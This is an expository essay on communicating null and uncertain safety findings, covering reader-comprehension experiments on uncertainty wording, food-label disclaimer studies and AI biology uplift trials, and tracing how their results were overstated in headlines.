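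Publishing a short and a long version of a finding helps only if the two agree. An editor can check this by tracing every statement in the short version to its support in the long one, then checking that the short version includes every qualification that would change a reader's conclusion. The second step matters more, because a short version can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true.

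Writers can also ask whether a sentence would have to change if the result did. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fails this check because it is true of both 1.1 and 1.97, while "roughly two" fits only 1.97 and so passes.

The most direct way to check the layers is to test them on readers. Researchers could randomly assign each person one version to read, then ask everyone the same questions, such as whether the company may have crossed its threshold. People who read only the sentence will know less and may be less sure, but their answers shouldn't lean in a different direction. If 10% of them answered yes to that question, compared with 60% of those who read the full report, the sentence would need rewriting.

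All of these checks require access to the longest version. Chan and Huamani report that METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for METR's own assessment until they can see what Anthropic removed.

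## How lay readers take "no evidence" and "inconclusive"

All three views assume that a developer can tell the public about missing or unclear evidence without misleading people. Researchers have tested this assumption by randomly giving people different versions of the same message and asking them all the same questions. Much of this research is about medicines, food labels and COVID-19, so it may not apply exactly to AI. The uncertain claim in a health message is usually that something helps, whereas in a system card it is usually that something could do harm.

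### A COVID-19 study in six versions

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, reported two nearly identical online trials, one in the United States and one in Norway. Participants read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses lowers the chance of catching COVID-19. That study was inconclusive, since glasses might reduce the chance a little or increase it a little.

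The summary came in six versions. Two described the overall uncertainty in plain words, such as "not very confident". Two used the official terms of GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to grade evidence, and two did not state the overall uncertainty. One version in each pair also gave the margin of error, or confidence interval.

The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians who didn't normally wear glasses. One question asked how sure they were about the effect of glasses. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure", and these are the shares who chose it:

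| Overall uncertainty | Margin of error | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | No | 21% | 42% |
| Not stated | Yes | 22% | 46% |
| Plain words | No | 37% | 53% |
| Plain words | Yes | 28% | 37% |
| GRADE terms | No | 33% | 42% |
| GRADE terms | Yes | 22% | 48% |

Plain words helped a little. The improvement was clear in the United States, but in Norway it could have been due to chance. Even with the best version, nearly half of the Norwegians and more than 60% of the Americans answered incorrectly. The official terms had no clear benefit.

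Readers did much better on the simpler question of whether they agreed that not enough is known to be sure. Among Americans, 67% agreed when the text had no statement of uncertainty, and 89% agreed when it stated the uncertainty in plain words. In Norway, about 80% agreed in both cases. Most people can therefore learn from a short text that the evidence falls short, but find it much harder to tell by how much.

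Showing people the margin of error raised the share who picked the right description of the result from about 2% to 27% among Norwegians and 28% among Americans, but most still got it wrong. Adding it to the plain words also meant that fewer people answered correctly about overall uncertainty, because more of them chose "very unsure". Holst and colleagues suggest that these readers saw two reasons for doubt instead of one. If so, a developer that lists every weakness of a fairly good test could make it look worthless.

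Plain wording also made readers less likely to find the summary helpful, so a developer can't judge wording by asking people which version they like. In some versions, stating the uncertainty made people less willing to wear glasses during a surge in cases, which is a sensible response to learning that the benefit is doubtful. In the United States, plain words with a margin of error cut the share of people who would probably wear or recommend them by about 20 percentage points.

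The part of the summary about harm was most like an AI safety finding. Participants read that glasses probably do not cause important harms, then said how sure they were of this. Only 31% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians chose the answer that matched the evidence, and neither the plain words nor the GRADE terms made a clear difference. About a third of the Norwegians were very sure, which the researchers think may be because serious harm from glasses seemed implausible. The researchers think the most likely reason Americans did better is that their summary explained that reduced vision could cause a fall, an explanation the Norwegian translation left out.

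Someone who finds it far-fetched that a chatbot could help build a weapon may likewise read "probably not" as "certainly not". Adding a sentence that explains how the harm could happen might help, although the trials did not test this directly.

The trials have other limits. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the American participants, for reasons such as answering too quickly or failing attention checks. The trials took place in the spring of 2023, when COVID-19 had become a less pressing worry. The effect of glasses was also so small that it would have been hard to explain in any wording.

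### How people fill the gap

When people learn that nobody knows how well something works, many assume an answer. McDowell and Kause (2021) showed this in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, an online experiment with 1,717 people. Participants read about two invented allergy medicines and learned how many people in 100 would have a strong reaction if they took a placebo, 50 for one medicine and 40 for the other.

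Each group got different information about the medicine itself. Some people saw a single figure, some a range, and some the results of two conflicting studies. The rest read that there were too few studies to make an estimate. Everyone then guessed how many people in 100 would have a reaction to the medicine.

In the group given no estimate, about half of the guesses implied that the medicine would benefit at least 20 in every 100 people. Fewer than a fifth matched the placebo figure, which would mean no benefit. This group rated the information as less certain, useful and trustworthy than the other groups did, but was about as willing to take the medicine as people who had seen a measured benefit. When the researchers later asked why there had been no figure, a quarter could not identify a lack of studies as the reason.

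McDowell and Kause think people presume that a treatment is likely to work if someone is testing it. What people would presume about an AI model that a company is testing for dangerous abilities is less obvious. Someone who reads "we don't have enough evidence to say whether Model M helps novices" may assume that a company wouldn't look for a danger unless it were real, or that a product on sale must be safe, so the statement could increase disagreement between readers.

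Participants who saw a range did much better. About two-thirds guessed its midpoint. Their guesses varied barely more than those of people who had seen a single figure, and they trusted the information about as much. McDowell and Kause therefore recommend giving an imprecise estimate, if there is one, instead of saying only that evidence is lacking.

This advice could mislead readers about AI risk. The ranges in the experiment were only 20 percentage points wide, so the midpoint was a reasonable guess. If readers took the midpoint of a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, they would arrive at about 1 in 20, which is close to the worst case. The participants were also better educated than the American public, and they were making choices about hypothetical medicines.

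Focus groups better show what people think when they read such statements. *Evidence-based health information from the users' perspective* (Hirschberg, Seidel and colleagues, 2013) analyses discussions among 94 readers of leaflets from a German health institute. About three-quarters of the leaflets said that studies were lacking or that the evidence was unclear, and so gave no firm recommendation.

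Readers' reactions ranged from confusion and worry to suspicion that the writers had a hidden agenda. One reader said of the lack of data, "I wouldn't feel safe starting such a therapy". Many wanted to know what they should do. Some could not see why a leaflet would cover a treatment with no proven benefit, but another reader of the same leaflet thought the information would be useful if a doctor prescribed the treatment. Sometimes people trusted the leaflet more because the writers admitted that the evidence was weak.

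Because the study was small and its readers were volunteers, it shows the variety of reactions but not how common each one is. Hirschberg and colleagues recommend that writers distinguish clearly between too little evidence to judge a treatment and evidence that it doesn't work. Genetic tests raise a similar problem when they find a variant of uncertain significance, a change in a gene that may or may not cause disease. A patient could mistake that result for a diagnosis or an all-clear.

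### Labels for weak evidence

American food regulators have probably come closest to testing the phrases that AI developers use. In 1999 a federal court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not ban health claims with weak support unless it first showed that a disclaimer would not stop them from misleading people. The FDA then set up a four-level scale. Well-supported claims, at level A, had no disclaimer. For the others, the label would say that the evidence was "promising but not conclusive" (B), "limited and inconclusive" (C) or "very limited and preliminary" (D).

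Readers did not reliably see these phrases as running from strongest to weakest, although the wording seems to follow that order. *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), a set of comments by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, presents evidence from five studies. In a sorting exercise by a food information group, only 22% of people could put one claim from each level in the right order, and a third thought the weakest claim had the strongest support. With random guessing, about 4% would get the whole order right and 25% would put the weakest claim first.

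Sorting should be easier than reading a real label, because people can compare the phrases side by side. Derby and Levy (2005), in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, tested label reading for the FDA. They showed 1,920 shoppers in five malls labels for invented versions of everyday foods. Each shopper saw two products and rated, from 1 to 7, how certain the scientific evidence was. Shoppers who saw the phrases for weaker evidence did not give reliably lower ratings, whether the disclaimer came before or after the claim.

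Derby and Levy also tried school grades. Some labels stated that the FDA had given the evidence a B, C or D, and others showed the grade as a ticked box. Shoppers now rated a B above a C and a C above a D, but a claim graded B or C could seem better supported than the same claim with no disclaimer. The increase was statistically significant for a B on tuna and a C on eggs. Only the D, on spaghetti sauce, clearly lowered certainty.

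This happened because shoppers compared the grade with what little they had assumed before. They didn't know that a claim without a disclaimer was supposed to have the strongest evidence, so they took a C as a modest pass from a government agency. If a developer published an "evidence grade" for only some of its safety claims, readers might likewise take a mediocre grade as a sign of official approval and a missing grade as a bad sign.

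In another part of the experiment, some shoppers first read a page about the research behind a health claim, then saw a label that mentioned only the nutrient. On average, they were more certain of the evidence than people who had seen just the health claim. Even when the page pointed out major weaknesses, they did not rate the evidence as any worse. Publishing the evidence therefore doesn't automatically make people more cautious, perhaps because a full page about research is impressive in itself.

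The FTC's staff had more success with words. In tests with about 1,300 people since 1998, they used advertisements for an invented vitamin supplement that was supposed to prevent cancer. These are the shares who thought scientists were "sure" that such supplements worked:

| What the advertisement claimed | Readers who thought scientists were "sure" |
|---|---|
| Scientists have proved it | 58% |
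| The evidence is promising, but scientists need longer studies to be sure | 22% |
| It is too early to tell, and some studies found no protection | 10% |
| Scientists disagree, and most studies found no protection | 5% |

The less certain wordings here describe the state of the research in full sentences, which may explain why they worked better than "limited and inconclusive". However, the comparison makes them look slightly better than they are, because the first claim was deliberately exaggerated. The FTC's staff included it to test whether any disclaimer could make a difference.

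Even wording that works on average can mislead many people. A third of those who saw the strongest disclaimer, which said most studies had found no protection, still rated the certainty of the science above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the FDA's experiment, 40% of the people who saw a written D for spaghetti sauce did the same. FTC staff suspected that a strong disclaimer contradicts the claim it is attached to, so readers have to decide which one to believe. "We found no evidence of danger, but we could not rule it out" puts readers in a similar position.

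FTC staff suggested stating the strength of the evidence at every level, including the top. The FDA later tested this in its *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, which compared the existing phrases with two alternatives, one that also described the evidence in words for level A and one that used grades from A to D. This time, disclaimers at levels C and D lowered people's ratings of the evidence. But people didn't consistently distinguish level A from level B under any of the three schemes, and those who saw a B or a C again expected a larger health benefit than those who saw a claim with no disclaimer.

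The distinction between strong and fairly good evidence was therefore the hardest to convey. That should worry AI developers, because it is close to the difference between claiming to have ruled out a risk and reporting a negative finding from a decent but imperfect test.

Regulators' wording can also be too negative. In a dispute over green tea, the FDA wanted labels to say that there was very little evidence that the tea may reduce cancer risk, and that the FDA therefore did not agree with the claim. This negated the claim instead of qualifying it, and a later version kept only the statement about very little evidence. Neither side based its assumptions about how shoppers would read the label on existing consumer research.

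The FTC's staff recommended a sorting exercise as an easy first check on new phrases. A developer could ask ordinary readers to put "we ruled it out", "we think it is unlikely", "we found no evidence of it" and "we could not rule it out" in order. If readers can't get roughly the intended order, they are unlikely to understand one of the phrases on its own.

### Researchers make the same mistake

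Scientific training does not reliably prevent people from misreading a null result. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. Each discussed at least one statistically nonsignificant result, and the researchers checked whether the article took this to mean there was no effect.

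They estimate that 81% of such articles made this mistake (confidence interval 76% to 85%). Only about 5% discussed in any detail the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The articles that made the mistake did not have significantly fewer citations.

The figure of 81% depends on some strict choices. Murphy and colleagues counted phrases such as "there was no difference between the groups" as mistakes, though some writers would defend them as plain descriptions of their sample. If an article was correct in one place and wrong in another, they usually judged it by the incorrect statement, because they thought that statement revealed more about what the writers believed. The statements were also hard to judge, and two people working separately agreed on whether a statement was a mistake about 79% of the time.

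A narrower count includes only articles that made a claim about people in general, such as "men and women do not differ". That share was 58%, so most of these articles make the mistake on either count. It was 62% in 2009 and about 56% in 2021. The researchers had expected an improvement after years of efforts to teach better statistics, but the change was not statistically significant. By their own argument, this result leaves open whether anything improved.

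Biologists and doctors also misread non-significant results. In their 2026 PNAS paper, *Beyond “non-significant” results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They say it appears in about half of research papers and conference presentations, a figure that the University of Oxford says comes from other sources. They recommend equivalence testing and have built a free online calculator for it.

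In Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), Tomek described how the mistake spreads. A paper reports detecting no significant difference. Later papers that cite it shorten this to "there was no difference", and their readers rarely check the original. One commenter on the article objected that policing such phrases was puritanical, since scientists can read the numbers for themselves. Tomek replied that many people read quickly and have little sense of how weak a study is, so they will remember whatever the authors wrote.

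The commenter's point carries much less weight for AI safety tests than for results that only specialists read, because AI safety results often pass from a system card to a news story and then to a headline. At each step, the writer is less likely to know how large the test was, and readers are less likely to check.

Some researchers make the opposite mistake and treat a null result as worthless. In a talk on equivalence testing, Fitzgerald (2024) cited evidence of a "null result penalty", in which people assume that a study without a significant result is low quality and hard to publish. Like a reader of the Model M result, then, experts can wrongly conclude that a negative finding proves there is no danger, or that the testers learned nothing.

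### When people reason well from absence

Logic textbooks have traditionally listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. It is the mistake of thinking something must be true because nobody has proved it false, such as believing in ghosts because nobody has shown they don't exist. If people were generally prone to it, there would be little hope of explaining negative findings to them.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue, contrary to the textbooks, that some arguments from ignorance are reasonable and that the textbook examples are weak ones. The strength of the argument that a drug is not toxic because tests have found no toxic effects depends on how well the tests detect toxicity. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't is weak because nobody has a test that would be expected to settle the matter.

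Readers can judge silence the same way. They learn something from a developer's silence about biological weapons if the developer always reports such dangers, but almost nothing if it reports them only when it chooses to.

People seem to understand this to some extent. In Oaksford and Hahn's research, participants found an argument from missing evidence more convincing when it rested on more tests and when its conclusion fitted what they already believed. They also found a positive result more convincing than a negative one. These effects all agree with Bayes' rule, at least in direction. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended the approach to other supposed fallacies, such as circular arguments, and argued that these too can be strong or weak depending on their content.

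The tasks in this research differed from those in the studies of food labels and invented medicines, which may explain why the findings look inconsistent. Oaksford and Hahn's participants judged an argument and could see how much testing supported it. A shopper who read "limited and inconclusive" was not told how many studies there were or what those studies could have detected. Lay readers may therefore be better at weighing a negative finding than the label studies suggest, if someone tells them how thorough the search was.

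For Model M, this would mean adding a sentence such as "six testers spent eight weeks on this, with a version of the model that doesn't refuse". Readers can see without calculating anything that this is more reassuring than two days of work by one tester. However, they may be worse at judging how much more reassuring it is, so a developer would still have to check that they don't come away too reassured.

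People can also take weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Medical Xpress (2011) reported experiments by the psychologists Fernbach and Sloman in which people had to decide whether to bet on a prediction. Those who saw mildly supportive evidence were less likely to bet on the prediction than those who did not see that evidence. One plausible reason is that they thought only about the weak evidence and forgot better reasons for believing the prediction.

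By Bayes' rule, a negative result from a weak test should make people slightly less worried. In the earlier example, it lowered the chance of danger from 20% to 15%. If the effect Fernbach and Sloman found applies here, a company that cites one weak test could leave some readers more worried than if it had not mentioned the test. A critic could exploit this by attacking only the weakest of a company's arguments. Fernbach and Sloman did not think the effect was inevitable, and their experiments were not about safety claims.

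### The cost in trust

Developers may worry that people will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. The research suggests that this depends on which kind they admit. They may be uncertain about the number itself, as when they can say only that Model M succeeds at most 1% of the time, or about the quality of the evidence behind it, such as whether the testers got the model's best performance.

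Admitting the first kind seems to reduce trust only slightly, especially if the developer uses numbers. McDowell and Kause cite 2020 work by van der Bles and colleagues that found few harmful effects overall. There was some sign that people trust information less when uncertainty is given in words rather than as a numerical range, although they may find the words easier to understand. In McDowell and Kause's own experiment, giving a range had no visible effect on trust. Saying that studies conflicted lowered it by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and saying that there were not enough studies lowered it by about 0.3.

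The glasses trials were less consistent. In Norway, people who read about the overall uncertainty trusted the summary less if it also gave the margin of error. In the United States, the drop was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

Admitting that the evidence is poor has a clearer effect. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,140 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Participants saw a chart of how much eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Every version of the chart gave the same figures, but some described the evidence behind them as "high" quality and others as "low".

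In the first experiment, with 949 people, average trust in the information was 4.7 out of 7 with the "high" label and 4.1 with the "low" one. People who saw "low" also thought eye protection was less effective and were slightly less willing to wear it. Every version of the chart was mistakenly missing a column of symbols, so this error can't explain the differences between the groups.

The researchers also compared these labels with a chart that did not mention quality. People who saw that chart responded much like those who saw "high". The differences between these two groups were not significant, though that doesn't prove there were none. People who saw "low" trusted the information less than either group, but the effect was small. About 60% of the people who saw no label trusted the chart more than the typical person who saw "low" did.

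Schneider and colleagues describe this as an ethical dilemma, because honesty about weak evidence can reduce trust and make people less likely to protect themselves. But the drop in trust is not really harmful. The researchers asked how trustworthy, accurate and reliable the information was, and information based on poor evidence is less reliable, so readers who lowered their ratings had understood the label. It would be harmful if they also stopped believing the source about other things, but the experiments' main questions did not cover that.

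Candour may even protect trust over time. Holst and colleagues suggest that people will find a change in official advice less arbitrary if they already knew the evidence was uncertain. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" misalignment risk is a change of this kind. Someone who knew in February how much the first rating depended on untested assumptions would have had less reason to feel misled in August. This is a reasonable hope, but the glasses trials could not test it because they measured reactions to a single message.

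The more immediate problem is that readers give the benefit of the doubt to a source that doesn't mention the quality of its evidence. Suppose two developers have equally weak tests. One writes that the risk is low but its evidence is poor, and the other writes only that the risk is low. If people respond as they did to the charts, they will trust the second developer's statement more. Each developer then has a reason not to mention the quality of its evidence, even if they would all prefer to be open about it. Requiring every developer to state the quality of its evidence would remove the advantage of leaving it out.

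## Trials of AI help with biology: null results and their headlines

Researchers wrote most of the messages in those experiments themselves. Uplift trials in biology let us follow real findings about AI from the paper to the headline. Several of the best-known trials found no statistically significant difference between people with and without AI.

### RAND's planning exercise

RAND, an American policy research institute, ran one of the first such trials, using chatbots from the summer of 2023 (RAND 2024). Teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two others also had a chatbot. Experts scored the plans' viability on a nine-point scale.

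Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher on average than the internet-only teams (P = 0.87), and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower (P = 0.25). Neither difference is statistically significant, but a trial with about four teams per group could have detected only a very large effect. For the first chatbot, the P value implies a confidence interval at least as wide as −1.3 to +1.6 points, so the result is compatible with the chatbot adding a point and a half to a plan's score.

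Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so RAND added a team with long experience of language models. That team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams, according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its members were also good at interpreting research papers, so their skill with chatbots may not explain the whole difference. But the ordinary teams probably didn't get the best performance out of the chatbots.

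RAND's key findings include the null statistical result and a much stronger claim about the chatbots, that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". No team produced a workable plan, with or without a chatbot. That is informative about those teams, but it doesn't show that the chatbots gave no help. RAND also noted that it had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful.

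Later summaries used even stronger wording. According to *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), an issue of RAND's newsletter, existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate" an attack. Walsh quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of one, and says this may be an overstatement because the exercise tested only planning. Both summaries state that there is no difference, although the exercise only failed to detect one.

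The news site DailyAI made a different mistake by reporting that teams with a language model wrote marginally less viable plans, when chance could easily have produced that difference. It did quote a RAND researcher, who warned that future models might be able to help even if current ones could not.

Specialists also simplified RAND's result. Within a week, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) said RAND had concluded that language models "do not increase information access at this time". RAND had scored how viable plans were, not access to information, and had found only that any difference was too small for its exercise to detect.

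### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

That OpenAI paper also reported the company's own trial, in which 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience each did five written research tasks. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Specialists scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but it had applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when researchers run many. Without a correction, 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if there were no real effects. With the correction, each P value in a set of ten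 tests would have to be below 0.5%. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been its only test.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it had set as its threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

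The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction and the cut-off score both hid a possible effect. He wrote that the correction makes sense when researchers are fishing through many unrelated questions, but this trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He also objected that the cut-off was arbitrary and discarded information, since an improvement from 4 to 7 would not count. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with one of the 25 without it.

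Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural main result, and OpenAI's own footnote supports this. His other evidence is weaker. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as four to one would favour it about 17% of the time. He also compared the fact that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks to five coin tosses landing the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include stronger experts could easily have done better on every one.

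The trial was too small to settle the question. If GPT-4 really raised the share of experts reaching the cut-off from 4% to 16%, a trial would need roughly 75 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI's trial had about a third as many. Marcus called for a larger trial with a single test registered in advance.

OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem when it wrote that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in tests of AI risk a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They recommend that researchers publish both corrected and uncorrected P values, and use equivalence tests instead of claiming "no significant difference".

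OpenAI summed up its result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" is wrong because the 0.88 uplift for experts was a best estimate, and the top of the confidence interval must be higher. A more accurate summary would have been "probably some uplift for experts, but we can't say how much".

Most people saw the result in an even shorter form. Marcus quotes Bloomberg's report, and Semafor also covered the trial. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, published *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*. A blog post, *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, shared a news story with comments.

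| How the result appeared | What changed |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg: GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk of helping people create threats | The accuracy of written answers became risk in the real world |
| Semafor: GPT-4 "only makes it slightly easier" to create a weapon | An uncertain difference became an established one, and answering questions became making a weapon |
| DeepLearning.AI: GPT-4 is "no more risky than online search" | "Not detected" became "none" |
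| Blog post: there is "only a small chance" that ChatGPT will help | The size of an effect became the probability of one |

Bloomberg took "at most" from OpenAI, which was responsible for that wording. DeepLearning.AI contradicted its own headline a few lines later by describing GPT-4 as barely more helpful than the web. The blog post included the news story's mention of the footnote on total accuracy. None of the four short versions mentioned that the estimated gain was more than three times as large for experts as for students, a difference that matters a good deal when considering who might misuse a model.

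### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

RAND and OpenAI both scored written work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

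Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks using low-risk materials. They worked without guidance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

The completion rate was 5.2% with AI (four people) and 6.6% without it (five people). The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, P = 0.759).

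The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial was much less able to detect an effect than they had intended. They calculated afterwards that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other analyses were more favourable to AI:

| Analysis | Result | Status |
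|---|---|---|
| Core task that most people completed, all participants | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without | Planned; P = 0.059 |
| Same task, only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without | Planned; P = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, using a model that pools data from all five tasks | 1.32 times the rate without AI (0.69 to 2.35) | Devised afterwards |
| A typical task of this kind, using the same model | 1.42 times the rate without AI (0.74 to 2.62) | Devised afterwards |

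The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. These results make it fairly likely that the models helped somewhat, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because many come from the same people doing connected tasks. Dropping participants who missed sessions can also make the two groups less comparable, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks separately.

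Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is stronger than the main result supports, because its interval extends to 2.62 and so includes increases that most people would call substantial.

According to the paper, the small number of successes limits how informative the main result is, and the result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so the trial can't show that novices could do those things. The trial may also underestimate what more skilled users could achieve with the same models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

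### Putting the interval into one sentence

An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 divides the possible effects of AI into those the trial excludes at the usual 95% level and those it allows:

| Effect of AI on the share of novices who finish | Compatible with the trial? |
|---|---|
| Cuts it to a fifth | No |
| Halves it | Yes |
| No effect | Yes |
| Doubles it | Yes |
| Triples it | No |
| Multiplies it by five | No |

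Whether this result is reassuring depends on the smallest effect that would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example. By that standard, the trial was conclusive about these novices and models, but it was inconclusive for someone who would worry about a doubling.

Whether a trial rules out an effect can also depend on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Before the results were known, a panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The predicted rate with AI is 2.25 times the rate without it, which is within the trial's interval for the ratio. But the predicted gain of 15 percentage points is outside the interval for the difference, which a standard calculation from the trial's counts puts at about −10 to +7 points. The panel's ratio could still be right,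 but so few people succeeded in the trial that even doubling the success rate would add only a few people in every hundred.

One sentence can cover both sides of the result:

In a 2025 trial, about 5 in 100 novices completed a set of laboratory tasks with AI, compared with 7 in 100 without it. This result makes it unlikely that those models tripled the success rate, but they could have doubled it.

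The sentence includes the population, the date and both limits. It leaves out the possibility that AI made people less successful, which matters less to a reader worried about misuse. It also leaves out the signs that AI helped with individual tasks, which could go in a second sentence.

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, published a summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The summary is mostly careful. It describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 models and explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. But immediately after giving the completion rates of 5% and 7%, it puts the likely effect for the average novice at "between 0.69x and 2.4x".

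Those figures come from the pooled model that the researchers devised afterwards, though a reader would naturally assume they come from the comparison of 5% with 7%. Using the pooled model makes the result look more precise and moves the estimate from slightly below 1 to above 1. Pooling is a reasonable way to get more information from a small trial, but Active Site should have told readers that it had switched analyses.

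Writers can also easily make small errors in describing a trial's participants. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post that is otherwise careful about the trial's design, describes the participants as 153 undergraduates, but only 81% of them were. The error matters little here, but it would matter more if a summary presented a finding about students as one about trained biologists.

Null results like this one can still be newsworthy. In *Covering Null Results*, a guide for journalists, Pinto (2025) points out that the absence of an effect in a well-designed experiment can challenge existing thinking. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote in a post for METR that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That was sensible, because the evidence made very large effects less likely. He also warned that findings full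 of caveats don't fit well with policymakers' demand for a clear yes or no.

### Positive results can grow too

In the same month as the laboratory trial, a study of computer-based tasks found a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

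*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, points out that accuracy was about 5% without a model and 17% with one. Those rounded figures give a ratio closer to 3.4, and most answers were wrong even with a model. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, began its summary by claiming that a model can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours. It then reported that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several of the tests.

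The ratio can sound too alarming by itself, and the 17% too reassuring, because the problems were so hard that a low score could still beat an expert's. Readers need both percentages and the experts' scores on the same problems. They also need to know that the work was done on a computer, which is probably partly why this study found a large effect and the laboratory trial did not.

The summary of a small trial can also be too positive. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a practical pilot study with OpenAI's models. Its newsletter says the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The pilot had only ten participants and its results were not statistically significant, so "suggest" would have been more accurate than "show".

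A small trial can give a clear answer if the effect is large. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI averaged 0.64 on a written planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, although no plan was fully viable. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which tested whether older models helped novices with practical work.

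### Newer models and older findings

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the age of the models was an important factor in the laboratory trial's result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

One core task required participants to make some choices on a computer before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made it look as if a lack of practical skill had stopped most of them. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

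The models often gave incorrect advice, but 2026 models no longer make several of their serious mistakes. Newer models also handle poorly written prompts better. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think that future trials could find a larger effect. The 41% may overstate how well the other participants could have done with the right choices, since people who made those choices may also have been better at practical work. Still, the findings of Rodriguez and colleagues are a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to a model released in 2026.

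Models have changed a great deal since the trial. The newest OpenAI model available to participants was GPT-5, which arrived in the final weeks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reported improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. Anthropic had earlier been unable to rule out that a model could significantly help people with basic training. By November 2026, it had judged that one of its models could.

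RAND's publications show how confusing undated conclusions can be. Nearly two years after RAND reported that chatbots did not increase the risk, it published Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. The two publications cover different generations of models and use different evidence, since Brent and McKelvey argue from historical cases instead of a new trial. Someone who remembers only the headlines would think RAND had contradicted itself.

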